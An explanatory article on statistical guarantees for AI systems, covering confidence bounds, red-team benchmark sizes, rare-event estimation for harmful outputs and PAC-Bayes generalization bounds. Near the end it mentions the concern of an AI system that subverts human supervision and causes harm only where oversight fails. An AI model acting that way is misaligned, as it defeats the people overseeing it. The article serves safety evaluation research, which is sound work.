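# Statistical guarantees for trustworthy AI: what they promise and what they assume

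## What is a statistical guarantee about a learned system?

A statistical guarantee is a proved statement that some quantity stays within a bound with a stated probability, given stated assumptions. Statisticians have worked with such statements since the 1930s. In artificial intelligence, they concern learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots and classifiers that read X-rays are examples. In the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) notes that generative systems sample their outputs from a probability model and by default come with no guarantee of correctness, safety or fairness. Statistical methods can supply some guarantees from the outside, using data on how the system behaves.

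### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot fails. A tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and a panel marks each reply as acceptable or failed. 20 replies fail, so the observed failure rate is 2%. The true failure rate, over all the prompts that users send, could be higher, because the sample may by chance contain too few of the prompts that cause failures.

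Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how much higher. The version below follows Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook. Score each prompt 1 if the chatbot fails on it and 0 otherwise. Write m for the average of the n scores and μ for the true failure rate. If the scores are independent of one another, then for any margin ε > 0

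P(μ − m ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

So the probability that the sample understates the true rate by ε or more shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. To turn this into an upper bound, the tester picks δ, the highest acceptable probability of ending up with a false bound, sets the right-hand side equal to δ, and solves for the margin:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 0.039. Adding it to the observed 2% gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.9%.

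The proof is short and shows where independence matters. Let S be the sum of the n differences between μ and the individual scores. The bad event is then S ≥ nε, which for any λ > 0 is the same event as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold, so the bad event has probability at most the mean of exp(λS) divided by exp(λnε). Because the scores are independent, the mean of exp(λS) is a product of n separate means. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), since every score lies between 0 and 1. The probability of the bad event is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

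The product step requires independence, and without it the conclusion can be false. Suppose a tester draws one prompt at random and submits it 1,000 times to a chatbot that always handles the same prompt the same way. If the true failure rate is 30%, there is a 70% chance that the tester sees no failures, in which case the formula gives an upper bound of 3.9%.

Under this formula, halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% with the same number of prompts only raises the bound from 5.9% to 7.9%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for pass-or-fail marks because it covers any scores between 0 and 1. An exact binomial calculation on the same data gives a bound just under 3%.

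### The parts of a guarantee

Every statistical guarantee has the same parts, and a reader needs to know each of them to understand the guarantee.

| Part | In the chatbot example |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity bounded | The failure rate |
| Population | The prompts that users send, from which the tester drew |
| Bound | 5.9% |
| Confidence level | 95%, which is one minus δ |
| What is random | Which 1,000 prompts the tester happened to draw |
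| Assumptions | Independent draws from that population; correct marks; a chatbot that nobody chose or adjusted using these prompts |

This quantity is called risk, the average loss of a system over a specified population of inputs, where the loss can be an error, a cost or a harm. The choice of loss affects how precisely a sample can estimate the risk. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm protects a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of possible losses, so 1,000 test cases would leave a margin of about 116,000 kroner on the average cost per case. A sample large enough to estimate a failure rate can therefore be nearly useless for estimating the average cost when failures are rare and very expensive.

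The population is easy to leave vague. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the US standards agency's publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The two need different calculations. In NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark.

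For a system in use, even the universe of similar questions may be the wrong population. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) compare such a system to a vegetable knife, which is likely to have a different probability of failing in a private household in Europe than in a commercial kitchen. Since nobody can write down a formula for "all kitchens", they ask for a description in words of how to gather random cases one at a time, clear enough that outside engineers would understand it in the same way. The test distribution is the population that the test cases come from, and the deployment distribution is the population that the real uses come from. Any difference between them is distribution shift, and the 5.9% bound applies only to the test distribution.

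Three assumptions recur throughout the subject.

Cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one comes separately from the same distribution. The chatbot prompts are i.i.d. if no draw affects any other and the population does not change while the tester is drawing.

Exchangeability means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. It is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. because it allows the cases to depend on one another. If someone draws both balls from a box holding one red and one blue, either order is equally likely, but the color of the first determines the color of the second.

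A statistical model is correctly specified if the true process behind the data is one of those the model allows. For example, a model in which failures rise steadily with prompt length is misspecified if failures actually jump at a particular length.

Stronger assumptions usually give tighter results. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence and scores within a known range, but no particular shape for the distribution, and it also holds for random draws without replacement from a finite collection. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to build sets of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate, requires only exchangeability. The regression models that NIST recommends assume more. They estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system, and they give narrower intervals than simple averages do, provided the model is well specified.

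### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that, over many repeated draws of prompts, at least 95% of the bounds the procedure produces would be true. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot fails on fewer than 5.9% of prompts. In the inequality, m is random because it depends on the draw, whereas μ is fixed but unknown. Once the tester has drawn the prompts and computed 5.9%, nothing random is left, and the true rate is either below that figure or above it. Seldin warns his readers about this, and admits that researchers habitually write the bound in a misleading form, as he does in his own book.

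Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, held that the stated probability no longer applies once the sample is in hand. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his answer to whether it still does, "obviously in the negative", and illustrates the point with a deliberately useless procedure. The procedure takes two observations and announces an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true value half the time, so the procedure has a confidence level of 50%, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

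People often misread confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. They found misreadings of confidence intervals in every kind of group, including people with long experience.

When Neyman first presented the theory behind this kind of guarantee, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He argued that people need the probability that the unknown quantity lies within the limits, and that to get it they must first judge how likely its various values were before the data came in. Neyman's position was that an interval supports a decision to act as if the bound were true, under a rule that is rarely wrong in the long run, and that belief does not enter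 into it. His approach suits a regulator who applies one rule to hundreds of systems, since on average at most one in twenty of the computed bounds will be false. (The share can be higher among the systems that pass, because a bad system needs an unusually favourable sample to pass.) But a hospital that buys a single system cannot turn the 95% into odds on its own purchase without the prior judgement that Bowley asked for.

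### Averages, worst cases and proofs

The chatbot bound is an average-case guarantee, which limits the failure rate over the whole population but does not show which prompts cause the failures. The 5.9% bound can be true even if 1% of the prompts are in Welsh and the chatbot fails on every one of them. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon University, argues for supplementing statistical estimates with proofs because a low error rate does not show what form the errors take. A worst-case guarantee limits the loss on every input in some set, however rare the input. The distinction matters most when a user deliberately looks for prompts that break the chatbot, because those prompts are not drawn at random from the population.

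The classical way to get a worst-case guarantee is formal verification, which Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes for ordinary software. Engineers try to prove that a program M has a property P, written M ⊨ P. For example, P might be that the program never deadlocks, which happens when its parts wait for each other forever. A proof covers every possible run, so it involves no sampling and no confidence level. If the property does not hold, the attempt may produce a counterexample that engineers can use to repair the program. But the proof often assumes a description E of the program's environment, such as its operating system, and it holds only as far as that description is right.

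A statistical guarantee also rests on a proof, but the theorem is about drawing cases and doing arithmetic on the results, so nobody has to look inside the chatbot. This is a large practical advantage, since Nessler and colleagues argue that nobody can predict analytically what training will produce in a model with millions or billions of parameters, and that such a model may work on several inputs but fail on another among them. However, the guarantee depends entirely on the population from which the cases are drawn.

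Wing's proposal for learned systems makes this dependence explicit. She writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including unseen data. The property can no longer cover all possible data, because a model is meant to work only on the kinds of data that the real world produces, and somebody has to specify what those are. Wing notes that the check would be circular if the assumptions behind D were the same ones used to build the model. She suggests either testing the description of D with separate statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough for people to inspect by hand and refining it from there. Both approaches still require assumptions about unseen data. A later programme, guaranteed safe AI, relies instead on an explicit model of the world.

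### "Trustworthy AI" as a research aim

Wing's proposal, which she headed "Verify, to Trust", extends earlier research on trustworthy computing to AI. By her account, *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies, laid the foundations of that research. The National Science Foundation began funding work on trustworthy computing in 2001, and Bill Gates made it a company-wide priority at Microsoft in January 2002. Over two decades, "trustworthy" came to cover reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical use. She warned that some of these properties, such as transparency, may never have a formal definition, and that a property can be verified only to the extent that it is defined.

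Policy documents mostly use "trustworthy" in this wide sense. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, fairness, transparency and accountability. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) concentrated on falsifiable claims by developers, which outsiders can judge likely or unlikely using audits, incident reports and other evidence. They added that such claims are only part of trustworthiness, which also depends on a developer's values and on whether people who are harmed have any recourse.

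Nessler and colleagues argued for the narrow, statistical sense. They objected that the 2023 draft of the EU AI Act demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They instead wanted the core of any assessment to be a defined population, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and tests on independent random samples. They considered human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary. That ranking is open to dispute, since a well-measured failure rate does little for someone who cannot appeal against a failure. Their complaint about documentation is harder to answer, because documentation that doesn't define both a population and a threshold gives an assessor nothing to test.

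By 2026 some machine learning researchers had made statistical verification a goal in its own right. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies it to alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers, its users or the people affected intend. The paper criticises common alignment methods for relying on empirical checks that offer limited protection against certifying an unsafe system by chance. It also warns that proxies, measurable stand-ins such as a learned judge's scores, can break the assumptions behind a certificate. A companion abstract, *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* (2026), applies the approach to fairness. This line of research is still small. The first paper was one of 122 posters at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's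 call for papers included interpretability, robustness, monitoring and the safety of AI agents.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes "statistical trust" as one of several attitudes among the practitioners interviewed. The study describes it as the hardest to put into practice, because the whole organisation around a system has to accept success criteria stated as distributions.

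From here on, we call a system "trustworthy" in the statistical sense if someone has stated a property of the system, a population, a bound and a confidence level, and others can check whether the assumptions hold. This sense covers fairness and safety whenever someone can express them as a quantity to bound, but it mostly excludes accountability.

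## What does testing a finished model establish?

Test results are easiest to interpret when the developers have stopped changing the model and every test case is a new, independent draw from a stated population. Each case then fails with the same probability p, the true failure rate, so the number of failures in n cases follows a binomial distribution. The bounds below follow from this distribution.

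### Bounds from counting failures

Suppose a tester runs n cases and none fails. One case passes with probability 1 − p, so by independence all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate is higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 5%, so the procedure rarely produces a false bound. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 cases without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

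Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. After k failures, their upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. For the chatbot that failed on 20 of 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 2.5% would produce 20 or fewer failures about 18% of the time, so the result is compatible with 2.5%. The probability drops to 5% at a true rate of about 2.9%, which is the upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality gave 5.9% on the same data. A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

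The interval is "exact" in the sense that it does not rely on a normal approximation and its confidence level is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. The actual level is usually a little higher because failures come in whole numbers.

### How much a clean result is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass this test 59% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

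Kaur's figures for the chance of a clean pass show how quickly a test of a given size stops being useful as harm gets rarer:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

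A likelihood ratio measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. The prior odds supply the prior judgement that Bowley wanted. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the ratio after 520 clean prompts is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of the higher rate at about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%.

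Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts, seeing no harmful replies is stronger evidence than seeing one if the higher of the two candidate harm rates exceeds 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, one harmful reply is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would usually have failed more often.

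How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Separating a given harm rate from half that rate then takes 915 prompts at 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. Kaur also shows that with at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can even halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The 100,000 is an assumed budget, though, and a developer who can pay for more prompts can lower this limit.

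A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can also shift the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose an expert attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to be capable of the harm, and few laboratories report results on one. Also, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial.

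Kaur compared eight public test suites on a harder task, detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another. If the worse model's rate is 1%, the chance of detecting the difference is 15% with XSTest (250 prompts), the lowest of the eight, 23% with AdvBench, and 59% with SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), the highest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. Yet seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of finishing with no harmful responses. None is large enough for the same to hold at a harm rate of 0.1%. These results compare only the suites' sample sizes, because Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites measure different things. XSTest, for instance, checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

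### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too, so 520 prompts contain less information than 520 independent draws. The usual correction divides n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. At the extreme, the tester who submitted one prompt 1,000 times had an effective sample size of one.

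Combining the design effect with the Clopper-Pearson method gives a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance, while Clopper-Pearson requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur therefore recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies from cluster to cluster.

Published results often omit the data readers need to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the harm rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses. In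 nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials.

### Choosing a model by its test results

A binomial bound also fails if someone picked the model because it did well on the same test cases. Suppose a company trains 50 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1.5%, and tests them all on the same 300 prompts. Each version has about a 1% chance of producing no failures. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one produces no failures is 42%. The company can then release that version with a "95% bound" of 1%, which is below its true failure rate.

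If the company fixed all 50 versions before testing, it can correct the bound by dividing δ by 50. The chance that any of the 50 bounds is false is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the total is at most 5%. A version with no failures on 300 prompts then gets a bound of 2.3%. Choosing a version on one test set and testing it once on another is usually better, because this brings the bound back to 1%.

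The problem gets worse if developers look at the results, change the model and test again. Over 20 rounds, each with a pass or a fail, about a million sequences of results are possible, and each could lead to a different final model. A correction that covers them all raises the bound on the failure rate after a clean pass to 5.5%. Developers learn much more if they can also see which prompts failed. They can then patch exactly those prompts and reach a perfect score while barely changing the true failure rate.

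*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way for one test set to be reused more times. The developer explores freely on a training set and sends each question about performance to a program that also has access to a hidden holdout set. If the training and holdout answers roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they disagree by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. In an experiment with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a classifier appear more than 60% accurate, whereas the reusable holdout correctly estimated its accuracy at near 50%. The protection runs out after a limited number of disagreements, and it requires that developers have no other access to the hidden cases, a condition that public benchmarks do not meet.

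### Very low failure rates

If one response in a million is harmful, a billion responses contain about 1,000 harmful ones. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million tests with no harmful responses to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Measuring a rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million samples, whereas 300,000 samples with no failures would show that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

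Engineers had run into this limit long before language models. The usual target for flight-critical aircraft software was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a figure. By the rule of three, that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming that to the required precision would again take an infeasible amount of testing. The same objection applies when a chatbot's developer multiplies its harm rate by a safety filter's miss rate.

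Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For someone with almost no prior information, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. Strong confidence that it will run for longer has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

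Testing a chatbot is much faster, because a developer can run many copies at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report work at OpenAI on samples far above Kaur's assumed ceiling. After the release of GPT-5.4, they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their automated audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times. They calculated that a kind with a rate of 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases in the sample, had a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The total chance of missing any of ten kinds at that rate was therefore at most 5%.

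The audit found nothing new, which supports the claim that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred at a rate above about 0.003%. That limit is nearly seven times the 0.00043% that the rule of three would give for a perfect detector. The assumption about the audit also has little evidence behind it, since the one new misbehaviour known from the period studied was fairly common. The method still misses rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

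### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Researchers have tried to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a prompt that usually draws a refusal may draw harmful instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It gives a tester information even when every observed reply was safe.

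They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and look at the prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

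ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Since the riskiest of n prompts typically sits where S is about 1/n, the line predicts how risky the worst prompt will be among 10,000 or 100,000.

To check the predictions, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts. The forecast was too low, which is the worse mistake for safety, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

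These are useful forecasts, but they have no confidence level. The method assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail, and that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer required repeated sampling, which takes a lot of computation. The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion uses would cover six.

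### Searching for rare failures

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a more precise problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their problem, low-probability estimation, is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output on inputs from a formally specified distribution, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to get close approximations of the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

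Their more successful approach was importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution Q, under which failures are more common than under the original distribution P, and corrects for this by weighting:

failure rate = average over draws x from Q of [P(x)/Q(x)] × [1 if x fails, 0 otherwise].

A failing input that is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every input that can fail. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token affects the output, to make failures more likely under Q.

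The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. One version splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into over four billion artificial ones. This requires no example of the failure, but it assumes the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method did better than random sampling and worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because searching for an input that causes a failure can be hopeless in principle. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

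Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark and found that both approaches make systematic errors. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The activation method overestimated, most of all for the rarest outputs. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true answers, which testers would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates were more scattered, and which method scored best depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates.

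*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to more realistic failures. It first shows why testing one reply per prompt is not enough. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave only its single most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had received at least one. The researchers then altered the model's activations to make an unsafe copy, sampled from the copy and reweighted the results. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a learned judge to recognise harm. Rewording a request sometimes changed its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of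 similar ones.

Kim and colleagues exploited the fact that failures cluster. On variants of one school mathematics problem, 82% of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Concentrating on such inputs cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. However, they left out model-problem pairs whose failures were too rare to study with their budget, which are the cases where testers most need help.

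*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest rates for which the estimates have been independently checked. The researchers train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the training. They could check the results only on small models, with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, because the checks take so many samples. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

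Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study rare events in models whose weights are secret by breaking each event into stages, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If an event has six stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, the event has a one-in-a-million chance, but a tester can estimate each stage's chance from a modest sample. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

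All these searches depend on finding the failures that matter for their large savings. If a search finds one kind of failure and misses another, its estimates can agree closely with one another and still be far too low. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues draw a fixed share of their samples from the original distribution. If that share is half of n samples, a kind of failure that the search never reaches can appear only in the n/2 ordinary draws. If it appears in none of them, the rule of three bounds its rate at 6/n, twice the bound from plain random testing. The Alignment Project, an international research fund of over £15 million, lists low-probability estimation among the problems it wants to fund. It is concerned about an AI system that tries to subvert human supervision and does harm only in the rare situations where supervision will fail. A search that learns from earlier failures may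 have no examples of that kind to learn from.

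## Can training data support a guarantee, and what justifies the i.i.d. assumption?

Every bound so far requires test cases that had no influence on the model. Developers usually have far more training data than test data, so a guarantee based on the training error, the model's error rate on the cases it learned from, would be convenient. But training selects a model for its low error on those cases, just as the company selected among 50 versions by their test results, and it selects from far more candidates. The training error can therefore be much lower than the model's error rate on new cases.

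Seldin compares training to picking an archer for a competition after giving each archer one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. Training searches a vast number of candidate models and keeps one that did well on the training data, so that model's training error is usually lower than its error rate on new cases. In the extreme case, a program that stores every training case with its answer and guesses on everything else has a training error of zero.

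### A penalty for description length

The company corrected for 50 versions by dividing δ by 50. The same idea works for an unlimited number of candidates if their shares of δ are unequal.

Write L(h) for the true average loss of a model h, with losses between 0 and 1, and L̂(h) for its average loss on n i.i.d. training cases. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each candidate a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1, and lets the bound for h be false with probability at most δP(h). For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) gives the margin

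ε(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The probability that at least one of the bounds is false is at most the sum of δP(h) over the candidates, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε(h) holds for every candidate at once, including the one training picks.

A convenient way to choose the weights is by description length. Suppose the developer fixes a code that writes each model as a string of bits, such that no model's string is the beginning of another's. If |h| is the length of the string for h, a series of fair coin flips spells out that string with probability 2^(−|h|). No series can begin with two different models' strings, so these probabilities sum to at most 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality. They can therefore serve as the weights, and the bound becomes

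L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Results of this kind belong to PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

With 10 million i.i.d. documents and a model that takes 8 million bits (one megabyte) to describe, |h| ln 2 is about 5.5 million. Dividing by 20 million and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 0.53. (With δ = 0.05, the other term adds only about 3 to the 5.5 million.) A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits if the code simply lists them, and its penalty is about 62. Since the loss is at most 1 anyway, this bound is "vacuous", meaning that it gives no information about the loss.

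| Length of description | Penalty with 10 million documents |
| --- | --- |
| 36 kilobytes | 0.1 |
| 1 megabyte | 0.53 |
| 3.6 megabytes | 1 |
| 14 gigabytes | 62 |

If a model makes no training errors at all, a different calculation can do better. A model with a true error rate above ε gets n independent cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). Setting this equal to δ2^(−|h|) gives

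L(h) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

An 800,000-bit model that makes no errors on the 10 million documents then has an error rate of at most 5.5%, compared with 17% under the square-root formula. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves this version and applies it to a learner that always picks the shortest model fitting the data. If some rule produces all the right answers, the model the learner picks cannot be longer than that rule, so a short rule guarantees a low error rate.

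The developer has to choose the code before seeing the data. If they train a model first and then invent a code that represents it as the single bit 0, the penalty is tiny, but the resulting bound guarantees nothing.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single model with a probability distribution over models. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

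L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

- P, the prior, is a distribution over models that the developer fixes without using the training sample.
- Q, the posterior, is a distribution over models that may depend on the sample in any way.
- L(Q) is the average true loss of a model drawn at random from Q, and L̂(Q) is its average loss on the n training cases.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved from the prior.
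- δ is, as before, the highest probability of a false bound.

If Q puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the bound is almost the same as the earlier one. The improvement comes from spreading Q's weight over many models. Suppose training finds a region of models that all work well, and the region holds a thousandth of the prior probability. If Q is the prior restricted to that region, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 7, however many parameters each model has.

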